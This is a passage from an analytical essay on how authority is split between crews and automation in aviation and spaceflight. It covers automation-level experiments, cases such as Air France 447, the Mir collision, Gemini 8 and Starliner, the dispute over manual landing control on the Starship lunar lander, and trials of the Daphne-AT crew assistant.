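Kaber and Endsley gave 30 students a busier task. Coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate as many as they could before the boxes reached it. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers compared ten levels of automation and, at random moments, handed the whole task back to the student for one minute.

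The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out a strategy they had chosen themselves, and with fewer when it also helped devise the strategy. But the help that most improved routine performance was also a problem in an emergency. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a similar experiment in which people who no longer carried out the task themselves recovered less well when the automation failed.

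A 2014 meta-analysis, also in *Human Factors*, pooled 18 experiments to see whether this trade-off was general. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

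| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

People with more automation thus performed better in routine operation and somewhat worse after a failure. The result for failures is less consistent than the average suggests. In five of the nine experiments, people with more automation did worse after a failure, while three experiments showed essentially no trend and one showed a weak trend the other way.

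The researchers also separately analysed six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This result is often taken to mean that trouble starts when the machine makes the choice, which is plausible and fits the 1995 experiment. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and they came from overlapping teams. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), one of the two, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system and found trouble with returning to manual control only with the most highly automated aid.

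In another of the 18 experiments, one close to real work in orbit, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people operate a simulated space robot arm. More automation improved their routine performance and reduced their workload, but it left them less aware of what was happening. A crew could easily prefer the version that left them least prepared to take over, because until it failed it would feel easier and give better results.

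Jamieson and Skraaning distrust predictions from experiments like these partly because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Another reason for doubt is that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. A professional crew might do better because they have more training, or worse because they have had years to get used to reliable automation.

I think the experiments are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but poor evidence of how large it is on a spacecraft. They support letting the crew decide how to respond to a slow cabin leak, but a designer can't use them to determine how many seconds the crew will need.

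### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), and then by hand using only the basic instruments.

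Their hand-flying had held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but on the approach to landing they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in just 3 of 48 cases. Things got worse when they had to abandon the landing and climb away, which is a busy few minutes. Flying on basic instruments, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round. The counts are clear in its table, which Flight Safety Foundation (2015) reprinted.)

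Their thinking skills had held up much less well. When the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They still knew how to use the older equipment, since all but one tuned the radio beacon correctly, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

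Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. When one altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 looked at the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. In the worst case, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All but one of the pilots followed the false speed until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half of them resolved the problem after one or two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

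The pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot, but only 7 percent when flying on basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more during the session had more stall warnings in the airspeed failure, with a correlation of 0.76. Perhaps pilots who let their minds wander when the automation is flying gradually lose the habit of reasoning about the flight. But the mind of a pilot who is less able to follow the flight may also wander more easily, so we can't infer from the correlation which causes which.

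The study also didn't test the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so we can't measure how much skill they had lost. All 16 said they'd had considerable training in the older way of navigating, which makes fading skills a likely explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers had also told the copilot, who was working for them, not to point out problems. A real crew would probably have caught some of the errors.

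Extra training may not be an easy remedy. Pilots who said their airlines had them practise puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots in the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had earlier recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosing faults rather than set responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also thought that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they get so little experience of failure.

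### Endoscopists before and after AI

The clearest evidence of skill loss with modern AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious areas on the video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that a higher rate reduces patients' risk of later developing bowel cancer and of dying from it.

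The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied how endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had begun to use it routinely. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 examinations done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

| | Examinations without AI | Found at least one adenoma |
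|---|---|---|
| Before routine AI use | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After routine AI use | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused it, the endoscopists missed adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients. That would be a large effect after only three months.

But the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning endoscopists to use AI, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found an association, but they could only adjust for what they had recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence on the question and treats this one as an early signal.

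AI might have the opposite effect on people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so individual differences could easily explain the result. Still, AI could both help a beginner learn what an adenoma looks like and make an expert look less carefully.

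The Polish endoscopists also knew when the AI was off. A crew whose assistant fails without warning would face the same loss of skill and would have to notice the failure as well.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had nearly the same failure that Casner and colleagues later simulated. Ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers changed to a control law without stall protection. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to take over and fly by hand, at night, at 35,000 feet.

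The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding the nose and engine power roughly where they were. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that neither copilot had trained in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. The aircraft also had no display of the angle of attack, which would have shown the stall directly. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and at times it displayed commands to raise the nose.

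The stall warning became misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot could have concluded from this that lowering the nose was a mistake.

Skill and information are hard to separate here. The crew might have distrusted the flight director if they had been better trained, but they might also have recovered with the training they had if the display had been better. They had less than a minute to prevent the stall. They had longer to recover from it, but the extra time was of little use because they didn't know they had stalled.

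### The Progress collision with Mir

The crew of the Russian space station Mir had more time but hardly any measurements. Progress cargo ships normally docked with Mir automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. On 25 June 1997, Russian mission control had the station's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, test a manual alternative. He steered the Progress from inside Mir with hand controllers while watching video from the cargo ship's camera.

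In an earlier test that March, the picture had failed and the Progress had flown past the station. Engineers suspected that the radar had interfered with the picture, so they switched the radar off for the June test. This left Tsibliyev without a direct reading of distance or closing speed. He had to judge both from how large Mir looked on his screen, often against clouds. His crewmates tried to find the cargo ship through the windows to measure its distance with a hand-held device, but saw it too late.

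Image size is a poor guide to speed from far away. For a station of width s at distance x, with the ship closing at speed v, the image grows at a rate of about

s × v / x².

At the same closing speed, the image grows a hundred times more slowly at 2,000 metres than at 200. An approach that is much too fast can therefore look slow until there is no room left to brake. The Progress hit Mir at about 3 metres per second, damaging a solar panel and puncturing the Spektr module. The crew saved the station by cutting the cables running through the hatch and sealing off the module.

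Tsibliyev had been in orbit for more than four months, so his ground training was at least that old. Early Russian accounts put much of the blame on him, which seems unfair because the test had removed the measurements that a safe approach depends on. The collision is better evidence that manual control needs proper displays than that out-of-the-loop operators perform poorly, since he was in full manual control throughout.

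### Gemini 8 and Starliner

On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini 8 capsule with an uncrewed Agena target vehicle. Less than half an hour later, while they were out of contact with the ground, the joined spacecraft began to roll. They suspected the Agena, which had given trouble before, and separated from it after trying to steady the two vehicles. The roll got worse because a thruster on their own capsule was stuck on, and the capsule was easier to spin without the Agena's mass.

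The capsule reached about one revolution per second, close to the point where the astronauts might have blacked out. Armstrong switched off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. This used about three-quarters of the re-entry propellant, and mission rules then required them to come home early.

The crew's first diagnosis was wrong, but they had time to find that out. They could feel the spin and see it on their instruments, and the falling fuel gauge for the capsule's thrusters suggested that the fault was in the capsule. They also didn't need to know which thruster had failed, because they could shut down one thruster system and use another. If Gemini had had only one set of thrusters, the same skill might not have saved them.

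The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner is a more complicated case, although people often describe it as a success for manual flying. On 6 June 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were approaching the International Space Station when the capsule's thrusters began to fail. Wilmore was flying by hand. He told Ars Technica in 2025 that after the fourth failure he no longer had full control of the spacecraft's movement. The flight rules called for abandoning the approach, but he was not sure he could fly the capsule safely away either.

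Controllers in Houston then told Wilmore to take his hands off the controls while they restarted the thrusters remotely. Enough thrusters recovered for the approach to continue, and Starliner docked automatically. In all, five thrusters had failed and four of them recovered.

Wilmore kept the capsule steady near the station while its thrusters were failing, which probably allowed time for a repair. But controllers on the ground restarted the thrusters, and software docked the capsule. The rescue also relied on a radio link with almost no delay, so a crew near Mars would have had to restart the thrusters themselves or have software on board that could do it.

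### Manual flying on Artemis II

On the first day of Artemis II, the crew flew Orion manually for 70 minutes, using cameras and the windows to judge their position relative to the upper stage. Nothing had failed, and the crew had rehearsed the manoeuvres and knew exactly when they would take control. The test therefore provides evidence about how Orion handles when it is working properly, but almost none about how quickly a crew could take over after a surprise.

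NASA does not appear to have published the crew's Cooper-Harper ratings, so we know that the pilots could fly the manoeuvres but not how much effort it took. We can't infer the effort from the older simulator study of Orion docking with the space station, because it covered an earlier design and a different task.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Time available | What the crew could see | Recent practice | What they had to do |
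|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Under a minute to prevent the stall | False speeds, then a misleading stall warning | None in this failure at high altitude | Hold the nose and power steady |
| Progress and Mir | Minutes | A television picture with no distance or speed | Ground training over four months old | Judge when and how hard to brake |
| Gemini 8 | Minutes | The spin itself, attitude instruments and a fuel gauge | Trained before launch that day | Shut down one set of thrusters and use another |
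| Starliner | Minutes, with help from Houston | The station ahead and working instruments | Trained before launch the previous day | Hold position while others fixed the fault |
| Artemis II | Planned, with no emergency | The upper stage, through windows and cameras | Trained before launch that day | Fly rehearsed manoeuvres |

The crews who kept control had several minutes, could see how the vehicle was responding, had trained recently and had a fairly simple job to do. The Apollo commanders who steered their landers by hand also had most of these advantages. Air France 447 shows that a simple job isn't enough if the crew can't recognise what the job is. The crew on Mir had time, but could not use it well without knowing the distance and speed.

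Lack of recent practice may be the most worrying factor for a Mars mission. The crews of Gemini 8, Starliner and Artemis II all had their skills tested within a little over a day of launch. The commander on Mir had gone more than four months without simulator practice, and a typical voyage to Mars takes longer than that. A Mars crew would need a simulator on board, and the findings of Casner and colleagues suggest using it to practice diagnosis and navigation at least as much as steering.

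We can't tell from five cases how much each factor matters, though, and anyone looking for the causes already knew the outcomes. If Armstrong had lost consciousness, investigators might have blamed the time he spent suspecting the Agena, and the instruments that now seem adequate would probably seem poor.

### Why accidents don't give a success rate

A designer who wants to estimate how often crews take over successfully needs

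successful takeovers ÷ all occasions on which a crew needed to take over.

Accident reports record failures well but include few successful takeovers, because a pilot who disconnects a misbehaving autopilot and lands normally may not file a report. If crews had to take over 1,000 times and crashed ten times, someone who read only the accident reports would see ten failures out of ten, although the true success rate was 99 percent.

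Air France 447 illustrates this. The BEA also examined about a dozen other cases of an A330 or the similar A340 losing reliable airspeed in cruise, and none of those aircraft crashed. Even these cases don't give a proper rate, since others probably went unreported. Spaceflight also has the opposite bias, because stories of astronauts saving the mission are famous, while cases in which automation corrected a fault before the crew noticed get much less attention. The record therefore doesn't allow a fair comparison between crews and automation either.

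In a simulator, the experimenter knows how many crews faced each failure and can calculate the proportion that got into trouble. When Casner and colleagues blocked the airspeed probes, 15 of 16 pilots reached a stall warning. With so few pilots, the 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 70 percent to nearly 100 percent. The result also doesn't show how many would have crashed.

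Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so their response times are likely to be too short. To estimate h for a long mission, researchers would have to let a crew live with reliable automation for months, then give them an unexpected failure, and repeat this with enough crews to see how slow the slowest were.

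## Manual control of a lunar landing, from Apollo to Starship

NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, for the first time since 1972, in a lander built by either SpaceX or Blue Origin. SpaceX's lander is a version of its Starship rocket, and the company disagrees with NASA about whether it gives the crew enough manual control. The dispute is a good test of the three views because engineers have to decide what a pilot's hand controller will do before they can finish the vehicle. The word "manual" is misleading, though, because the Apollo commanders, who all landed by hand, left much of the work to a computer.

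### How Apollo commanders landed

An Apollo lunar module came down on a single engine, and the crew and the computer shared the flying roughly as follows:

1. For most of the descent, the computer steered and controlled the engine while the crew checked its progress.
2. At about 7,000 feet, the craft tipped forward so that the commander could see the landing area. The computer displayed an angle, and by looking along that angle on a scale marked on his window, he could see where it was taking him. If he didn't like the spot, he nudged the hand controller and the computer aimed for a different one.
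3. In the last few hundred feet, he switched to a mode in which he set the craft's tilt and the computer held it there. Each click of a separate switch changed the rate of descent by one foot per second, and the computer adjusted the engine to match.

Tilting the craft moved it sideways, because the engine then pushed partly sideways. If the engine is supporting the craft's weight, a tilt of angle θ gives a sideways acceleration of

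a = g × tan θ,

where g is the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared. A tilt of 10 degrees for ten seconds builds up a speed of nearly 3 metres per second, and the pilot has to tilt the other way to lose it again. The commander could concentrate on this because he didn't also have to balance the craft or work the throttle.

In the second step, the commander only gave the guidance computer a new target. In the third, his tilt commands bypassed guidance and went to the flight control system, so this step comes much closer to NASA's current requirement, which rules out choosing from a menu.

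On Apollo 11, the computer was heading for a crater surrounded by boulders, so Neil Armstrong took over, flew past it and landed with less than a minute's propellant left. On all six Apollo landings, the commanders planned to fly the last part by hand. No crew ever let the computer touch down, so we don't know how many automatic landings would have gone wrong. *The Mars Tax*, an opinion piece in The Space Review critical of Starship, says backup manual controls "had to be engaged" on all six landings, which misleadingly makes it sound as if the automation failed each time.

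Manual control didn't guarantee a good landing. On Apollo 15, the engine kicked up dust that hid the ground, and David Scott landed on the edge of a small crater he couldn't see. The lunar module ended up tilted about 11 degrees. NASA's limit for the new landers is 8 degrees, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*.

A pilot who wants to look around for a landing site also needs propellant. Each second of hovering uses as much as changing the craft's speed by 1.62 metres per second, so a 40-second search uses as much as a change of about 65 metres per second. If the designers don't provide that reserve, the pilot can't use the hand controller to reach another site.

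### Taking over during the descent

In *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions*, Hainley, Duda and colleagues (2013) had people fly simulated landings in which control passed from the autopilot to the pilot. When the pilots took over, their workload rose, their awareness of the situation fell, and they had less attention to spare for altitude, fuel and hazards on the ground.

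This is a reason to switch early and to give the pilot only part of the flying, as Apollo did. It is a weaker reason to deny the pilot control altogether, because the study measured the drawbacks of taking over but not those of being unable to.

How much that delay matters depends on the failure. Suppose a lander is descending at 2 metres per second. A pilot who sees boulders below from 150 metres up has 75 seconds to move, which is enough even for someone who needs ten seconds to adjust. If the engines cut out at 30 metres, the lander hits the ground in about five seconds. If thrust returns after two seconds, the lander must decelerate at 0.6 metres per second squared to stop in time. If thrust returns after four seconds, it must decelerate at 4 metres per second squared, more than six times as much, because it is falling faster and has less room to stop. A pilot can therefore be left to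 handle the boulders but not the engine failure.

### What the Inspector General found

NASA requires that a crew be able to take manual control in every phase of a landing mission. In March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) disclosed that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether the Starship lander meets this requirement. Its report, *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (IG-26-004), also found that NASA's own tracking of the risk "indicates a worsening trend", as quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026).

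The auditors were particularly worried about the critical design review, at which NASA and the company check that the detailed design is ready to build. If the two haven't agreed on a solution by then, the auditors warned, it "may lock in automation as the only available landing method". The alternative would be to change the design late, which would cause delays. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting the requirement.

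SpaceX does not appear to have explained its position publicly. It might dispute what the requirement means, or it might think its present controls are sufficient. New Space Economy, a trade website, describes the argument as one about the intent of the requirement, which suggests that some form of crew control exists and that NASA doesn't think it goes far enough. Nobody outside the programme can judge who is right without knowing which commands the crew can give.

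Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions about manual control when the auditors wrote. Manual control of its lander, Blue Moon, might therefore turn out better or worse than Starship's.

### The Crew Dragon waiver

NASA has given SpaceX a waiver of this kind before, for the Crew Dragon capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. The crew still had controls, and on the first crewed flight, in 2020, Doug Hurley steered the capsule by hand in a planned test near the station.

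By then SpaceX had flown about 20 cargo missions to the station over eight years with an earlier version of Dragon. Those flights provided good evidence about navigation, approach and re-entry, but less about docking, because the station's robotic arm caught the cargo ships. Dragon first docked by itself on an uncrewed test in 2019. Crew Dragon had flown 12 crewed missions to the station by 30 September 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The waiver has worked out well so far, although NASA couldn't have known that it would when granting it.

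Starship has no comparable record. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports 13 suborbital test flights since 2023 and one that reached orbit. WAM's *SpaceX's latest Starship engine failure could affect Nasa's Moon mission programme* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that one of the three main engines shut down unexpectedly on the orbital flight in September 2026. Starship still reached orbit and deployed satellites, but the mission ended several hours early. The recovery could be cited as a reason to trust the automation and the engine failure as a reason not to, but both provide little evidence about landing on the Moon.

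The two jobs also differ in a way that more test flights wouldn't change. A capsule approaching the station can usually stop or back away while people work out what is wrong, but a lander close to the ground is constantly burning propellant and soon has to land or abort.

### How much the test flights will show

NASA requires both companies to land on the Moon without a crew before they carry astronauts. One success would be weak evidence of reliability, because a lander that failed half the time would still have an even chance of passing. SpacePolicyOnline reports that the test vehicles also don't have to carry life support, airlocks or, in Starship's case, the elevator that takes the crew down to the surface. Without that equipment, they will weigh less than the crewed landers and respond differently to the same thrust.

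An uncrewed landing tests the automation, and the next crewed mission will do little to test manual control. CBS News reports that the Starship on Artemis III, planned for Earth orbit in 2027, will have no crew cabin and that the astronauts won't be able to enter it. Under current plans, the first astronaut to fly a Starship lander by hand in space may do so on the way to the Moon's surface, with only simulator training.

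The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2025 that delays to Starship could leave the crew without the time or facilities to train properly on its controls, according to The Space Review. Late hardware therefore weakens manual control by encouraging a waiver and by leaving the crew less ready to use whatever controls they get.

### A tall lander on a dark slope

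The landing site strengthens the case for both pilots and automation. Apollo landed near the Moon's equator, but the new missions are going to the south pole, where slopes can reach 20 degrees and the sun is always low. Starship will stand 171 feet (52 metres) tall. If it came to rest at the 8-degree limit, its top would lean about 7 metres to one side.

A crew may well need to reject the landing site the computer chooses. But it is hard to tell an 8-degree slope from a 12-degree one by eye, in long shadows, from a cabin more than 35 metres above the landing legs. The pilot will need camera, radar or laser measurements, which might come from the same instruments the computer is using. If a faulty altimeter feeds both the guidance computer and the pilot's display, the pilot can take control but will make the same mistake as the computer.

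Robotic landers have shown how serious such faults can be. By May 2026, four had launched under NASA's commercial delivery programme, according to NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*. One never reached the Moon. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright, but both of Intuitive Machines' landers, Odysseus in 2024 and Athena in 2025, ended up on their sides after trouble with their altitude measurements. These landers were cheap and uncrewed, so they aren't a fair guide to how often Starship would fail. Their problems do support the advice in *Landing is only the beginning* (Kelso, 2026), written by a former Space Shuttle flight director, to design a lander for sensor failures as well as normal performance.

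Manual control is supposed to help with failures that are missing from NASA's risk calculations, so those calculations can't settle whether a crew needs it. NASA accepts a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations, and New Space Economy reports that current estimates show Starship meeting this limit. But the estimates can include only failures that someone has thought of, and the auditors noted that early Apollo and Shuttle flights were riskier than NASA believed at the time.

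### What has changed since March

Two of the auditors' five recommendations concerned crew safety. One asked NASA to review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed. According to New Space Economy, the review is to happen before NASA certifies the landers, and certification comes after the critical design review. This makes the recommendation a modest step, because NASA could carry it out in full and still learn the lessons too late to change the controls cheaply.

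NASA had already announced a new mission plan in February, after the auditors finished their work. The plan turned Artemis III into the test in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to Artemis IV. Turner (2026) argues in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* that the disagreement over manual control will outlast the redesign. In May, the Inspector General's office still described NASA and SpaceX as disagreeing.

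The auditors expected SpaceX's critical design review in August 2026 and Blue Origin's in July. By late 2026, neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have announced the result of the Starship review, an agreement on manual control or a request for a waiver. A NASA chart in Creech's *NASA’S Human Landing System* still lists a critical design review for Blue Origin's 2028 landing as a future milestone.

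NASA has since revised both companies' contracts and flight plans. SpaceX will add two demonstrations of its crew cabin, and Blue Origin will add tests with people operating the system. Either company could use its additions to try out manual control, but NASA didn't mention that in its announcement. NASA intends to wait as long as possible before choosing which lander goes first. This gives the agency some bargaining power, because it could in principle prefer the company with the better controls, though readiness for 2028 seems likely to matter more.

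### What each view would require of the lander

People who want the crew to have final authority would refuse the waiver. They would accept an automatic landing as the normal plan, provided the pilot could bypass guidance at any point before touchdown. The pilot would need a way to judge height and drift that doesn't depend on the navigation computer, enough propellant to search for better ground, and practice shortly before the descent. NASA would also have to test whether crews could land in a simulator with a misleading guidance computer.

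Supporters of automated authority could accept a lander with no manual touchdown, and might want its software to stop a pilot from descending too fast or landing on a slope that would tip it over. But their argument holds only if the machine's data is good enough for the authority it has, so they should ask for independent sensors and several uncrewed landings at the weight of the crewed vehicle. Starship hasn't met that standard, so even this view does little to justify a waiver for SpaceX now.

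Designers who divide authority might start from Apollo and add automatic protection against the fastest failures:

| Part of the descent | Software | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Braking from orbit | Steers and controls the engines | Monitor, and can abort |
| Approach | Measures slopes and marks hazards | Accept or move the landing point |
| Last few hundred feet | Holds the tilt and descent rate | Steer, or leave the landing to the software |
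| Sudden engine failure | Responds at once | Learn what it did, then choose what to do next |
| Sensors disagree | Warns the crew and stops using the doubtful data | Land if they have a reliable view, otherwise abort |

This seems the best of the three for a lunar landing, because the descent involves both slow problems that suit a pilot and fast ones that don't. The hardest entry to write is for a conflict near the ground, when the crew think a spot is safe but the sensors measure a slope of 12 degrees. Both could be wrong, and the lander has propellant for only one more attempt.

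## Whether an assistant that only advises needs limits

Many of the AI assistants that researchers propose for crews would only read the telemetry, suggest what has gone wrong and leave the decision to the crew. That puts them at about level 4 on the ten-point scale of automation. It is reasonable to argue that such an assistant needs few limits. It can't fire an engine or close a valve, and the crew can ignore bad advice, so restricting it would mostly deprive them of help.

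The opposing argument is that an adviser can have a great deal of authority in practice. Suppose a crew approve 95 percent of an assistant's correct recommendations and 90 percent of its wrong ones. The crew have the final say every time, but they stop only one in ten of the wrong actions it recommends.

Time pressure can have the same effect. If checking a diagnosis takes four minutes, a crew with ten minutes to respond to a cabin leak can check the assistant's suggestion and reject it, but a crew with only two minutes must obey or guess. Near Mars, nobody on the ground could answer in time. Whether an adviser needs limits therefore depends on what people do with its advice, especially when the advice is wrong.

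### How Daphne-AT works

One of the few crew assistants with published test results is Daphne-AT, which Daniel Selva, an aerospace engineer at Texas A&M University, developed with colleagues and NASA funding. It helps with faults in life support, the equipment that keeps the air breathable. The team tested it in their laboratory and in HERA, a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live through simulated missions. Selva, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, describe its main parts. Together with later accounts, they suggest roughly this sequence:

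1. Daphne receives live telemetry, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and alerts the crew when a reading leaves its normal range.
2. It compares the pattern of abnormal readings with the "signatures" of known faults. Rising carbon dioxide and falling oxygen, for example, could mean that the unit that removes carbon dioxide has failed.
3. If several causes fit, it lists them. Later versions also show how likely each one is.
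4. It looks up the procedure for the suspected fault, and the crew carry it out.

Daphne takes most of its answers from a knowledge graph, a database of several hundred linked entries on components, their faults and the procedures for fixing them. The entries come largely from procedures that HERA crews already used. Daphne can therefore be very reliable on faults in the database, but it has no procedure for a fault that nobody entered.

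The early version also couldn't use anything the crew noticed. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a broken sensor. A crew member could find out which it was by looking at the filter, but couldn't tell Daphne. The team planned a version that would prompt the crew for such observations. They also gave up on the spoken interface in HERA, where speech recognition worked much worse than in the laboratory, probably because of echo.

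Other assistants also have little direct power. Astronauts on the International Space Station have tried CIMON, a floating robot. *COSMIC* (2026), a study of emotional support for isolated crews, describes assistants like it as mainly procedural tools or mobile interfaces. The European Space Agency uses a language-model assistant to help flight controllers on the ground diagnose faults. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes simulator flights that tested, in part, how much an assistant called AIR-DA could help a pilot flying an airliner alone, with no colleague in the cockpit to question its advice.

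### Strong results in the laboratory, weak ones in HERA

For the laboratory study, 12 graduate students each worked through two sessions in a virtual copy of the HERA habitat, one with Daphne and one without. They had to resolve five faults in each. Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, give these averages:

| Measure | Without Daphne | With Daphne | p-value |
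|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload, as participants rated it | 65.97 | 45.53 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness, as participants rated it | 4.41 | 5.19 | 0.052 |

Participants also took less time with Daphne, according to Texas A&M Engineering's summary of the full study, published in a journal in 2025. The gain in overall situation awareness was too small to rule out chance, but participants rated their understanding of the situation higher.

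Resolving 50% more faults is a large benefit. But without Daphne, the students had to rely on a manual of about ten pages, which is slow to search when an alarm is sounding. Some of the benefit may have come from replacing the manual with a faster reference.

The HERA crews were engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals, and each mission lasted 45 days. In the first mission, each crew member faced six faults individually, three with Daphne and three without, and the crew then faced six harder ones together. Texas A&M Engineering reports that, in the end, Daphne did not significantly affect how long HERA crews took to resolve faults, although Selva and his team had reported early on that all their results showed significant improvements.

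Selva offered several possible reasons in an interview with the podcast This Week in Space (2025). The HERA crews had more experience and training than the students, and more time to learn the equipment. They also had a one-page emergency chart, based on those used on the space station, which listed the symptoms of each fault beside its cause and procedure. He thought such a chart may be as good as Daphne, or even faster, for a simple, familiar fault. He expects assistants to help more with complex or unknown faults.

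The chart seems a convincing explanation, because it contained much of the information Daphne would have given them. Selva's hope that Daphne would help with unknown faults remains largely untested, and a system that matches readings to known signatures is poorly suited to them. The trials were also small, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, reports 16 people in four missions. Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews of four, perhaps because it includes a second campaign.

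Josan measured trust with a widely used 12-item survey. The average total was 30.67 in the laboratory, 25.95 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.60 when they worked as a group. She doesn't give the range, but if she subtracted the negative items from the positive ones, it would run from −28 to 44, and all three scores would be fairly high. Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the experienced crews may not have trusted Daphne less than the students did.

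Selva noticed that a couple of airline pilots were more reluctant than others to use Daphne. At least one of them was also the mission commander and wanted to keep control.

Daphne almost always gave the right answer in these trials, which is their main weakness as evidence about authority. A crew who followed it blindly would have done as well as one who checked everything, so the trials can't show whether crews used good judgement or simply obeyed.

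### Explanations and ease of use

The team later made Daphne give wrong advice on purpose. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 30 people to a version with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed faults in two sessions, and Daphne explained its recommendations in only one of them.

Participants performed better with explanations and reported more trust, confidence and situation awareness. The accuracy of the advice affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust in Daphne. This is worrying, because trust should fall when the advice gets worse, but with about ten people at each level of accuracy, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Selva told This Week in Space that trust rose and fell as Daphne got answers right or wrong, so people may have reacted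 to individual errors without ending up with very different overall opinions.

Another experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of explanation. Basic explanations described likelihood in words, while advanced ones gave numbers and detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those cases.

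Features other than explanations also go with higher trust. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski of NASA's Ames Research Center tested Playbook, a program astronauts could use to plan their own day. It marks an activity in red if its placement breaks a rule. Each of the 31 participants completed nine trials, either fitting 24 activities into a nearly empty schedule or rearranging a full one.

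Participants' trust in Playbook averaged 5.94 on a 7-point scale, measured with the same survey as in the Daphne trials. Trust didn't correlate significantly with their general tendency to trust automation, their workload or their scheduling experience. But participants who found Playbook attractive, efficient and dependable trusted it more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.69. Participants answered the surveys on trust and on these qualities at the end, so some may have rated everything highly because they liked the program.

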